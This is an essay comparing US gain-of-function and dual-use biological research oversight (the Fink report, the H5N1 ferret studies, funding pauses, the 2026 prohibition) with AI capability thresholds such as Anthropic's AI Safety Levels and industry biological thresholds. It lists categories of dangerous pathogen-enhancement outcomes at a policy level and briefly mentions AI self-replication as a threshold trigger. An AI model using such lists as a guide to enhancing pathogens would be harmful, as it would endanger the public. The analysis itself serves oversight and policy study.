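# Gain-of-function and dual-use research oversight as a precedent for AI capability thresholds

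## What gain-of-function oversight is, and what an AI capability threshold is

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger property. Biologists do it routinely, and most of it is harmless. For example, they have engineered bacteria to make human insulin. In policy debates, the phrase refers only to research that makes a pathogen (a microbe that causes disease) more transmissible, more harmful or harder to counter. Since 2012, the United States government has tried to oversee such research with a series of review policies, a funding pause from 2014 to 2017 and, in July 2026, a ban on federal funding.

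An AI capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in an AI model at which a developer or regulator requires further safeguards or a halt. The ability often involves biology, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, but it can also be skill at breaking into computer systems. People who write these thresholds have looked to the rules for biological research because both require someone to decide in advance which results would be too dangerous to handle in the ordinary way, even though the work promises benefits and nobody knows exactly what it will produce. The biological rules are also old enough to have a record, which critics consider poor.

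### Terms from biology

Several terms recur throughout the rules. Transmissibility is how easily a pathogen passes from one host to another, virulence is how severe an illness it causes, and host range is the set of species it can infect. Biosafety means protection against accidents, and biosecurity means protection against theft and deliberate misuse.

"Dual use" is an arms-control term for civilian technologies that can also serve military purposes. The National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004) applied it to the life sciences, where the same techniques can improve human health or help a hostile government or individual develop weapons. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, conceded in its *Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences* (2014) that much life-sciences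 research could count as dual use in this sense.

Regulators therefore needed a smaller category, which they called dual-use research of concern (DURC). The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the definition from the US policy of March 2012. The definition covers life-sciences research that can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that someone could directly misapply to pose "a significant threat with broad potential consequences" to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security.

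A potential pandemic pathogen is one that is likely to spread widely among people and cause severe disease. It becomes an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen (ePPP) when research makes it more transmissible or more virulent. DURC is mainly about what a malicious reader could do with the results, while the ePPP category covers the danger from the organism itself, which could escape from a laboratory even if the research were never published.

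"Gain of function" has had no settled official meaning. The 2014 funding pause covered only studies that made influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more able to cause disease, or more transmissible among mammals by respiratory droplets, according to CenterWatch's *U.S. government institutes funding pause on gain-of-function research*. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) introduced a category of "dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research" that covers any biological agent, including those that attack crops. The 2026 policy could therefore prohibit an experiment that widened the host range of a wheat fungus, if the possible consequences were grave enough, although the 2014 pause did not cover such work.

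### The Fink report and its experiments of concern

The dispute over such research began in the months after the terrorist attacks of September 2001, when letters containing anthrax heightened existing fears of biological weapons. The National Research Council, the working arm of the US National Academies, convened a committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink, and its 2004 study became known as the Fink report. The committee found that existing rules on genetic engineering protected laboratory workers and their surroundings from dangerous organisms but did not address the misuse of knowledge. It also found that no national or international body had the authority to weigh a proposed experiment's potential for misuse against its benefits before the work began.

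To fill the gap the National Academies committee named seven classes of "experiments of concern" that informed scientists should discuss before anyone carried them out, or at least before anyone published them in full detail. These were experiments that would:

- show how to render a vaccine ineffective;
- confer resistance to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent;
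- make a pathogen more transmissible;
- alter a pathogen's host range;
- enable a pathogen to evade diagnosis or detection;
- enable someone to turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon.

Each class describes an outcome, regardless of which organism or technique produces it. Wain-Hobson (2026), a virologist who campaigns against risky pathogen research, points out that most of the seven outcomes in the 2026 prohibition go back to the Fink report, and a comparison of the two lists confirms this. What happens to experiments on the list has changed far more than the list itself. The committee wanted experts to discuss such experiments and expected most of them to go ahead.

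The committee planned to build its review on an existing system. Since the 1970s, NIH guidelines had governed work with recombinant DNA, which is genetic material spliced together from different sources, and about 400 institutional biosafety committees already checked such work locally. Under the plan, these local committees would also look for experiments of concern and pass difficult cases to a national advisory committee, and possibly to the director of NIH. The committee wanted to leave publication decisions to scientists and journals because it feared that a vague official category of "sensitive but unclassified" findings would frighten researchers away from biodefence. It also warned that American rules would give little protection unless other countries adopted them.

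The government quickly acted on one recommendation by creating the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a standing panel of scientists and security experts, to advise it on dual-use research. The government did not create the system of advance review. Officials were still drafting an oversight policy in 2011, when two experiments of the kind the committee had described came to public attention.

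### The H5N1 ferret studies

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that rarely infects people and does not pass easily between them, but it often kills those it infects. About 60 per cent of the people with known infections had died by early 2012. Scientists did not know whether the virus could evolve to spread among mammals until two teams with NIH funding found that it could. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo. Each team produced a modified virus that travelled through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers commonly use as stand-ins for humans. Fouchier's team submitted its paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka's team submitted its paper to *Nature*.

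The finding warned public health officials of a threat, but it could also have shown someone else how to create that threat. The government asked the NSABB to review both manuscripts, and the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the methods and other details that would allow replication. The government passed this advice to the authors and editors on 20 December 2011. *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011), from the news service of CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, called this step unprecedented. The advice was not binding, but the journals indicated that they would comply if someone devised a way to give the full details to scientists who needed them.

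In February 2012, the World Health Organization brought 22 participants to Geneva, where they read the full and redacted versions of two H5N1 papers under tight security. They rejected redaction for these papers for two practical reasons. No mechanism existed for sending the restricted details to laboratories around the world while keeping them confidential, and because the methods were not new, a knowledgeable scientist could work out what the editors had removed. The participants preferred full publication, after a public explanation of the work and a review of its safety.

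The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts, and reversed itself. According to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the members voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's data and methods after further clarification. The majority gave weight to the benefits for monitoring the virus in the wild and to the harm of withholding information from countries where it circulates. The members also disagreed about the facts. The majority thought that Fouchier's mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and transmissible through the air, so they judged the data "not immediately enabling", while the minority judged them immediately and directly enabling. The Scientist reported that in April the health secretary and the director of NIH sided with the majority.

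The reversal need not count against the board, since the authors had clarified their results and the members had received new information, some of it classified. But it shows how much depends on interpretation, even when the experiment is finished and the experts have the whole manuscript. The board's findings also repeated its earlier point that scientists and officials should identify dual-use problems early in the research, not when a manuscript is ready for publication. Its members asked the government for guidance on "gain-of-function" studies, a term they still put in quotation marks, and wanted a detailed analysis of risks and benefits before anyone conducted experiments that change a virus's host range or mode of transmission.

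### The researchers' own moratorium

On 20 January 2012, during the dispute over publication, 39 influenza scientists, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day pause on some H5N1 research (CIDRAP, *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*, 2012). They agreed not to do research likely to make highly pathogenic H5N1 viruses more transmissible in mammals, or experiments with live H5N1 viruses that already spread between ferrets. Other work on H5N1 continued. NIH and other US agencies promised to observe the pause as well.

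Such suspensions are rare. Grady (2012), in *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*, could name only one earlier case in American biomedical research, the moratorium of 1974 to 1976 on some recombinant-DNA experiments. Writing in *Science* at the end of January, NSABB members described "another Asilomar-type moment", a reference to the 1975 conference in California where biologists discussed safety rules for recombinant DNA. But the members had discussed a moratorium on communicating results, whereas the researchers' letter dealt only with experiments.

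Calling the moratorium "voluntary" also needs some qualification. Fouchier acknowledged that he and his colleagues were worried the government would move to stop their kind of research, and he called it a pity that it had come to a moratorium. The 60-day length was a compromise. Anthony Fauci, whose institute at NIH had funded both studies, said that researchers were uneasy about an open-ended halt, while Michael Osterholm, an NSABB member, doubted that anyone could agree on an international plan in that time.

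Osterholm was right. The Geneva meeting asked for the pause to continue until authorities had settled the safety conditions for future work. In October 2012 its initiators were still arguing for its end (Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka, 2012, *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended*). It ended on 23 January 2013, just over a year after it began. In *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues (2013) declared that some countries had met the aims of the moratorium and others were close. They told scientists in the United States, and those abroad with US funding, to wait until the government had set its conditions. They argued that a transmissible virus might emerge in nature anyway, so the benefits of studying one outweighed the risks, but they estimated neither. The scientists who wanted to do the work had both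 set the terms of the pause and judged when they were met.

### The American rules since 2012

The government's first general policy appeared in the middle of this affair, and six further measures followed.

| Date | Measure | What it does or did |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | DURC policy | Federal agencies review the research they fund or conduct on 15 listed agents and toxins. |
| September 2014 | Institutional DURC policy | Universities and other institutions review their own research for DURC. |
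| October 2014 | Funding pause | The government suspends new funding for certain gain-of-function studies of influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. |
| December 2017 | P3CO framework | The health department reviews proposed ePPP research before funding it. |
| May 2024 | Merged policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025 | One policy joins the DURC and ePPP rules and renames the second category "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential". |
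| 5 May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | The president orders an end to federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research and a revision or replacement of the 2024 policy. |
| 20 July 2026 | 2026 policy | The government prohibits federal funding of DGOF research and replaces the earlier policies. |

Events drove much of this timetable. Butler and Ledford noted in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that the NSABB reversed itself one day after the 2012 policy was released. The Congressional Research Service (2025) traces the October 2014 pause to the H5N1 debates and a series of unrelated safety lapses at government laboratories. The pause affected 18 projects, 7 of which later received exemptions.

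The most recent policy changes have left researchers waiting for final requirements. Institutions had prepared for the 2024 policy, but the day before it was due to take effect, the White House ordered it revised or replaced within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement came more than ten months after that deadline, and it still needs guidance from each funding agency. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gives mid-November 2026 as the planned implementation date. Projects that NIH has flagged as potentially dangerous remain on hold until it issues its own requirements, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

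All seven measures work mainly through federal funding, so privately funded laboratories have largely been outside them. The 2026 policy's drafters acknowledged that stopping all DGOF research in the United States would require an act of Congress.

### Terms from AI

Developers of advanced AI models set out their thresholds in a safety framework, a published policy that states which capabilities they regard as dangerous and what they will do when a model reaches a threshold. They check for this by running dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something harmful or help a person do it.

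For weapons, the usual concern is uplift, which is how much the model increases a person's ability to cause harm beyond what they could do without it. Suppose 10 out of 100 novices complete a harmless laboratory task using the internet, and 25 out of 100 comparable novices complete it using the internet and an AI model. The uplift on that task is 15 percentage points. The comparison group is essential because a model that only repeats what a textbook contains may look alarming but add nothing. Drawing conclusions about real weapons from the harmless task requires further judgement.

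Anthropic currently uses a threshold called "CB-2", which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company reported that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. As with Fouchier's manuscript, evaluators had to decide whether worrying evidence showed the specific danger described in a written standard.

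A red line is stricter than a threshold because it marks a capability, behaviour or use of AI as off limits whatever safeguards a developer offers. The American biological rules contain both. The 2012 policy works like a threshold, since research that meets its definition goes to review and may continue with precautions. The 2026 prohibition on funding DGOF research is closer to a red line.

### What it means to cite a precedent

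Citing the biological rules as a precedent for AI is an argument by analogy. Unlike a legal precedent, which can bind later courts, the US government's decisions about influenza do not bind AI developers or legislators. The analogy can serve as a template to copy, as proof that something can be done, or as a warning. Each use requires different evidence, and an objection that defeats one may not defeat the others.

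Using a precedent as a template requires the most evidence, because whoever copies a rule has to show that it worked and that the conditions that made it work also exist in the new field. The Fink committee had a fair case for copying recombinant-DNA review, since many of the experiments that worried it already went before the local committees that did that review. It rejected nuclear controls as a template by the same reasoning. Those controls depend on restricting physical access to weapons and fissionable material, and the National Research Council thought it futile to imagine restricting pathogens and biotechnology in that way, because the materials, skills and information had already spread around the world.

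One example is enough to prove that something can be done, but it supports a new proposal only as far as the two are alike. The 2012 moratorium proves that competing laboratories in several countries can agree to stop a line of research they believe is valuable. But it involved a few dozen scientists, a narrow class of experiments and willing funders, so it falls well short of showing that a whole industry could halt.

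The failure of a biological rule is of little use to people setting AI thresholds unless the cause of the failure is also present in AI. In the H5N1 affair, one plausible cause was the timing of the review, which began after the viruses had been made and the papers submitted to journals. An AI developer that first tests for a dangerous ability when a model is ready for release is in a similar position.

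## Which AI documents cite the biological rules, and for what

AI thresholds and red lines draw less on the biological rules than the frequent comparison between the two fields suggests. None of the documents compared below cites the DURC policies or the P3CO framework, and gain-of-function research appears only once, in a footnote. The only biological system that an AI developer adapted in any detail was the biosafety level scale, which covers how laboratories should contain dangerous microbes but not whether an experiment should take place.

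### The documentary record

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, revised it in October 2024, and rewrote it in February 2026. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* describes the 2024 changes. Version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares the biological thresholds of six member companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as of May 2025.

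Campaigners wrote the remaining documents. The earliest is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute published *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) nine days later.

Calls for AI red lines became more frequent in 2025. In March, members of an expert council wrote the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*. On 22 September, campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urges governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. Supporters explained the idea in *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website. In December, 76 experts discussed possible red lines at a closed session in London, and the organisers published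 the results in The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*.

| Document | Date | Biological rule or event named | What the drafters borrowed | Use of the precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, pause letter | 22 March 2023 | Gain-of-function research, with no rule or date | The claim that society has paused it | Proof that a pause is possible |
| Future of Life Institute, FAQ | 31 March 2023 | The 1975 Asilomar conference | A halt followed by safety rules | Proof, and partly a template |
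| Anthropic, policy version 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Biosafety levels | Numbered levels with increasingly strict safeguards | Template |
| *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* | October 2024 | Biosafety levels | The same scale, now for safeguards only | Template |
| World Economic Forum, red lines article | March 2025 | None | Nothing from biology; the models are aviation and nuclear energy | None |
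| Frontier Model Forum, brief | Thresholds as of May 2025 | None | Nothing | None |
| OpenAI's biological thresholds, as the Frontier Model Forum quotes them | May 2025 | The "CDC Class A" list of agents | A yardstick for how dangerous a new agent would be | Template, for one definition |
| Google DeepMind's biological threshold, as the Frontier Model Forum quotes it | May 2025 | None | The adjective "dual-use" | None |
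| *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* | After the September 2025 launch | None | Nothing from biology; the models are nuclear power and aviation | None |
| The Future Society, report on red lines | Session of 4 December 2025 | The Biological Weapons Convention | An existing ban that courts might extend to AI | Template |
| Anthropic, policy version 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | None | Only the name "ASL", for current safeguards | None |

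None of these documents could have cited the US funding prohibition of July 2026, because Anthropic's version 3.4 took effect 12 days before it and the campaigners' texts are older. But they could have cited the DURC policies and the P3CO framework, which had been public for years.

A missing citation does not prove that a rule had no influence. Anthropic planned its first biological evaluations with biosecurity specialists, and the Frontier Model Forum consulted people from universities, industry and government. Some of these people probably knew the DURC rules well. But Anthropic did acknowledge other influences. It credited the AI researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models, with developing the idea of a responsible scaling policy, and it mentioned government proposals on AI. Some scholars have proposed rewriting the DURC rules for AI, but neither the companies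 nor the red-lines campaigners presented their own texts as adaptations of those rules.

### How biosafety levels became AI Safety Levels

Biosafety levels (BSL) run from 1 to 4, and each adds precautions to the one below. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and NIH describe them in a laboratory manual. Students working with a harmless strain of *E. coli* need only BSL-1, an ordinary bench and basic hygiene. *Salmonella*, which makes people ill but is usually treatable, calls for BSL-2. The bacterium that causes tuberculosis can spread through the air and kill, so laboratories handle it at BSL-3, with controlled entry and air that flows inward. Ebola virus requires BSL-4, where researchers wear sealed suits with their own air supply or work through sealed cabinets. A laboratory chooses the level based on what the microbe can do and what the staff plan to do with it.

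Anthropic wrote that its own scale, AI Safety Levels (ASLs), was "modeled loosely" on biosafety levels. ASL-1 was for systems that plainly posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess. ASL-2 was for models with early signs of dangerous ability, such as providing information about biological weapons that a search engine could not find, but too unreliably to be practically useful. Anthropic placed Claude 2, then its current model, at this level.

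A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks, or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help. The company promised to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model.

Strictly speaking, the number in "ASL-3" referred to the precautions. "BSL-3" is a standard for laboratories, although people also speak of a "BSL-3 pathogen", and Anthropic intended "ASL-3" to work the same way. Before training an ASL-3 model, the company had to secure its computers well enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The company could release the model only after experts had tried and failed to get help from it with a catastrophic attack.

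The main difficulty was telling when a model had reached the next level. Anthropic promised to test for this every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method. It designed the tests to trigger early, with a sixfold safety margin. If real danger began at 60 units of effective compute, for example, the test would trigger at 10. A model that fell just short of triggering it at 9 units would be tested again by 36, well below 60. If a model triggered the test before the precautions were ready, the company would pause training.

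A microbiology laboratory does not need such a margin, because a culture of tuberculosis bacteria will not turn into Ebola virus as it grows. Anthropic acknowledged that the highest biosafety levels cover specific pathogens that exist today, whereas its own higher levels described systems that nobody had built. It also expected to need levels beyond ASL-4, while the biological scale stops at 4.

### What Anthropic left out

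Biosafety levels set out how laboratories should handle an agent. Under the DURC policies and the P3CO framework, reviewers consider whether an experiment should go ahead, and on what conditions. A laboratory can meet one set of requirements without meeting the other. Fouchier's and Kawaoka's teams made their H5N1 viruses in enhanced BSL-3 laboratories. Some critics thought the work belonged at BSL-4, but stricter containment would not have settled whether anyone should make such viruses or publish the methods.

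Anthropic adapted only the containment scale, so its policy assumed that development would continue. The company wrote that its goal was to make the use of more capable models safe, "not to prohibit development" of them. A pause under the policy would therefore last until the right precautions were in place. The policy came closest to rejecting a model outright in its instructions for a model that unexpectedly passed the next level during training. Staff had to lock down the weights, and senior executives would decide whether to delete them. The policy did not require anyone to decide beforehand whether a model was too dangerous to train.

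The policy also contained no test of benefits. Containment rules normally don't, since a trivial experiment on Ebola virus needs the same BSL-4 laboratory as an important one. But reviewers of DURC and ePPP research have to weigh an experiment's potential benefits against its risks, and under the P3CO framework they also had to consider whether a safer method could answer the same question. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer would have to show that a less capable model, or one without detailed knowledge of pathogens, could not deliver most of the same benefits. Anthropic's 2023 policy treated the benefits of more powerful models as a reason to proceed but did not require the company to demonstrate them for any particular model.

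Timing is another difference. The health department reviewed proposals for ePPP research before any money was spent. Anthropic promised to forecast a model's abilities before each training run, including the likelihood that it would reach the next level. These forecasts could have been used to approve or refuse the run, but the company described them as information for its executives and board, and said that they were not "hard commitments".

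This choice is defensible because a test of a partly trained model provides evidence about something that exists, while a forecast may be wrong. Reviewers who had only a plan for a training run would know much less than the NSABB's members, who had a finished manuscript to judge. A developer that relied on such a review might reject harmless models and approve dangerous ones.

Anthropic copied biosafety levels, but the ePPP rules fit its problem better. Biosafety levels work best for microbes whose properties scientists already know. The ePPP rules were written for researchers who might create something with properties that no known pathogen has, which is closer to training a larger AI model. Anthropic compared its task to "building the airplane while flying it", a difficulty that the designers of P3CO also faced.

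Biosafety levels also gave Anthropic little help with releasing a model, because laboratories do not offer their pathogens to the public. The company had to write separate "deployment measures". Under one of these, it would in rare cases give a small group of vetted researchers access to potentially harmful biological abilities, for purposes such as cancer research. This resembles an idea from the H5N1 affair, although the policy does not mention the affair.

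The journals needed a similar arrangement for the details of the ferret studies, but none existed. An AI developer that runs a model on its own computers can create one because it controls who may log in. It loses that control if it publishes the weights, and Anthropic acknowledged that a model released this way might be unable to pass its safety tests.

The name "safety level" is misleading because the ASL-3 containment measures mainly protected against theft, whereas biosafety levels mainly protect against accidents. Biologists would call protection against theft biosecurity, and the United States regulates it through other rules, such as the Federal Select Agent Program.

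### How Anthropic moved away from the scale

Anthropic gradually loosened the connection with biosafety levels. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* still described the company's standards as "Inspired by Biosafety Levels", but from October 2024 the term ASL referred to groups of safeguards rather than models. The company now set separate capability thresholds and matched safeguards to each. A model could therefore need stronger safeguards because of one dangerous capability without being reclassified as a whole.

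In March 2025 Anthropic withdrew its promise to define each level before reaching the one below. It explained, and repeats in the policy's change log, that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". This undermined the main reason for copying the biological scale. A pathogen's transmissibility, virulence and available treatments can together place it in one of four groups, each with a standard set of precautions. An AI model might be very good at finding flaws in software but poor at helping with laboratory work, and the precautions for one ability may do little to reduce the risks from the other.

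Version 3.4 retains "ASL-3" as a name for protections already in use but does not mention biosafety levels. Anthropic found a fixed list of controls "overly rigid" for future models, and now asks what argument a developer would have to make to show that the risk was low. If a model could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, for instance, the developer should make a strong argument that neither ordinary use nor theft of the weights would make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require restrictions on the model's answers and some protection against theft, but does not specify the details.

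The same policy requires Anthropic to address a question that was missing in 2023, whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Anthropic must publish its answer, with reasons, in Risk Reports every three to six months. This question is much closer to what DURC and P3CO reviewers ask, although Anthropic does not cite either policy. The procedure differs. P3CO reviewers worked for a government department and saw the proposal before the research began. Anthropic's reports cover models that it has already released or put to use internally, with a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable one. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, make the final decision.

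Anthropic's experience is the best available evidence on whether a biological scale can serve as a template for AI thresholds, and it is mostly discouraging. After less than three years, the numbered levels survive as labels for existing safeguards. But the evidence is one company's account of itself, and other considerations changed the policy at the same time, including Anthropic's conclusion that it could not promise to keep risks low regardless of what its competitors did. The record also does not show that a version of DURC or P3CO would have worked better, since no company in the table tried one.

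### Sharing the word "dual-use"

The term "dual-use" is common in AI policy, but its use does not by itself show that AI developers have adopted the DURC rules. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that "AI systems are dual-use technologies", and the Frontier Model Forum applies the term to the capabilities of advanced models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used it in the title of draft guidance on the misuse of "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models.

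In the rules on dual-use research of concern (DURC), the words "of concern" narrow the field to something officials can regulate. Calling an AI model dual-use places it in the broad category that biological regulators found unworkable. Borrowing from DURC would mean adopting something more specific, such as its test of direct misapplication, list of agents, classes of experiment or system of institutional review.

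Google DeepMind's threshold uses the term "dual-use" but does not take its criteria from the DURC definition. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a model reached the threshold in 2025 if it could significantly assist a "low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols" and thereby substantially increase that person's ability to cause mass casualties. Here "dual-use" describes only the laboratory procedures. The threshold depends on the person's lack of resources, the amount of help and the number of possible deaths.

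OpenAI came closer to borrowing from the biological rules. One way a model could reach its "Critical" level is by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat comparable to a new "CDC Class A biological agent". The CDC's top category, which includes the agents that cause anthrax, smallpox and plague, is meant to help public health authorities prepare for biological attacks. OpenAI used it to indicate how severe a new threat would have to be, but did not adopt any rule about which experiments scientists may do.

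The Frontier Model Forum's brief has "biosafety" in its title but concerns people who would deliberately make a weapon. A biologist would probably have used the word "biosecurity" instead.

### The industry's shared threshold

The Frontier Model Forum identified one threshold that all six companies had adopted in slightly different forms. A model crosses it if it significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with what they could do using other resources. The companies preferred this kind of threshold to a numerical limit on risk, which is difficult to estimate, or a limit on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but only a rough guide to what a model can do.

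The Forum recommended using the threshold mainly to decide on further assessment or stronger safeguards, so a company will not necessarily stop when the threshold is crossed. It gave this advice because information alone may not be enough to make a weapon, since a person also needs materials and access to a laboratory. This use of the threshold resembles the 2012 DURC policy, although the Forum did not draw the comparison.

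The baselines vary more than the word "consensus" suggests. Anthropic compared a model's help with the online resources of 2023, OpenAI used the tools available in 2021, and Amazon used whatever research and tools were publicly available. The choice of baseline can change the result even when a model's abilities stay the same. If public tools improve each year, a model measured against them may seem to add very little, while a comparison with 2021 would show how much easier the task had become overall. But a fixed year becomes less informative about what one more model adds. The Frontier Model Forum left open which baseline to use.

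The companies wrote that the help must be "significant", "meaningful" or "material". The Forum found that these words left each developer to judge how much help was too much and made companies harder to compare. It suggested that the industry might work towards an agreed meaning. In the meantime, it advised developers to combine several kinds of evidence, including whether a model could help with obtaining materials, fixing failed procedures or releasing a weapon.

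The biological rules could have served as a warning, because the DURC definition also depends on a "significant" threat, and the members of a single board, the NSABB, split in their vote on Fouchier's paper. Six companies using different tests and baselines, with no appointed board to vote on cases, are likely to disagree more often.

### The footnote in the pause letter

The only explicit reference to gain-of-function research comes from outside the industry. The Future of Life Institute wrote in its 2023 letter that society had "hit pause" on other potentially catastrophic technologies and could do the same with AI. A footnote gave four examples: human cloning, heritable changes to human DNA, gain-of-function research and eugenics.

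The footnote gives no country, date or rule, so it could refer to either the influenza researchers' voluntary moratorium of 2012 or the US funding pause that began in 2014. Both had ended by the time the letter appeared, and some of the research had resumed. The example can still be accurate, since a temporary pause is a real pause, and the letter itself asked for six months. But the institute did not explain how the biological pauses worked or what they achieved, so the footnote supports only the claim that such pauses have happened.

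In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute answered the question "Have we really done something like this before?" with a different case, the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA. Scientists had halted some experiments before the conference, where they prohibited certain kinds of work and set rules for the rest. This example suited the letter better because the institute wanted AI laboratories to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, and the pause before Asilomar had led to a set of rules.

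### Why the red-lines campaign looked elsewhere

Advocates of AI red lines have mostly taken their precedents from engineering. The World Economic Forum article calls for developers to give high-confidence guarantees that their systems will stay within the lines, as aviation and nuclear energy companies do. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* makes the same comparison, noting that nuclear operators must prove a very low probability of failure before they may run a plant, even if they do not yet know how to build one that reliable. It counts the EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose AI among existing red lines, but the prohibitions it lists, such as public social scoring, have nothing to do with biology.

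Engineering has an obvious appeal for the campaigners, who want to require developers to prove safety in advance. DURC and P3CO reviews relied on expert judgement about risks and benefits, which would look weak beside that requirement. The US government's later ban on funding might have suited the campaigners better, but its rules did not yet exist.

According to The Future Society, several participants at the London session wanted to base red lines on the Biological Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Rivalry between the United States and China made a new binding treaty unlikely, so they suggested asking international courts to interpret the existing prohibitions as applying to AI. The session did not reach full consensus on any red line.

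Treaties provide a strong basis for saying that nobody should use AI to make a biological weapon. They are less helpful in deciding which questions an AI model should refuse to answer, because most people who ask about dangerous pathogens are not making weapons. One red line discussed in London would require safeguards to stop AI systems from generating chemical formulas, molecular structures or protein sequences that someone could use to make a weapon. Read literally, this could block much ordinary medical research, since a scientist developing a vaccine may need the same protein sequence as someone making a weapon.

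The World Economic Forum article had already warned that one possible red line, "advising on weapons of mass destruction", was hard to define, because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intentions and existing knowledge. The OECD post proposed making such lines more precise by describing clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable behaviour, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them. American biologists and officials have been arguing over a similar grey area since the Fink report of 2004. The campaigners did not draw on that debate, although it concerns the part of their proposal they found hardest to write.

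## Listing what is dangerous: experiments in biology, capabilities in AI

A rule about dangerous research is usable only if scientists can tell which projects it covers. American rules have defined what they cover by listing dangerous organisms, dangerous results, or both. People who write capability thresholds for AI have a similar choice between testing what a model knows about particular pathogens and testing for general abilities, such as designing a virus that spreads more easily.

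### Agents and effects in the American rules

The 2012 policy required both a listed agent and a listed effect. A project went to review if it involved one of 15 agents and toxins, and if scientists could reasonably anticipate that it would produce one of seven effects. The agents included Ebola virus, highly pathogenic bird flu and the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague. Reviewers then decided whether the project met the full definition of DURC. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, reprinted the seven effects and used them as a starting point for testing AI. They cover experiments that would:

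- make an agent or toxin more harmful;
- disrupt immunity, or the effectiveness of a vaccine, without clinical or agricultural justification;
- make the agent resistant to useful treatments or preventive measures, or harder to detect;
- increase its stability, its transmissibility or the ease of spreading it;
- alter its host range or its tropism, meaning the kinds of cell and tissue it infects;
- make a host population more susceptible to it;
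- generate or reconstitute an eradicated or extinct agent.

The 2024 policy had two categories, and *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) lists the outcomes for both. Category 1 covered DURC, with a longer list of agents and nine outcomes. Most of the added outcomes came from splitting old effects in two. For instance, resistance to treatment and evasion of detection became separate outcomes.

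Category 2 covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. It applied to any organism that research could turn into a significant threat to public health. Three of the four outcomes were greater transmissibility in humans, greater virulence in humans and better evasion of human immunity. The fourth was generating, using, reconstituting or transferring certain pandemic pathogens, including eradicated ones and ones that researchers had already enhanced.

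In 2026 the U.S. government dropped the agent list and described the change as a move to a "risk-based approach". The seven outcomes in the new policy are close to the effects listed in 2012, but they apply to any biological agent. The definition includes microbes, toxins and infectious material that can harm people, animals, plants or other organisms, or that can spoil food, damage equipment or degrade natural resources. The prohibition applies if the research could also have "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system.

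A change in the wording on immunity could affect vaccine research. The old version excluded work with a clinical or agricultural justification, but the 2026 version replaces that exclusion with a footnote that calls for weighing any contribution to medical countermeasures against the possible harm.

| Policy | Agents covered | Effects or outcomes | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 15 agents and toxins | Seven | Does the work meet the definition of DURC? |
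| 2024, Category 1 | A longer list | Nine | Does the work meet the definition of DURC? |
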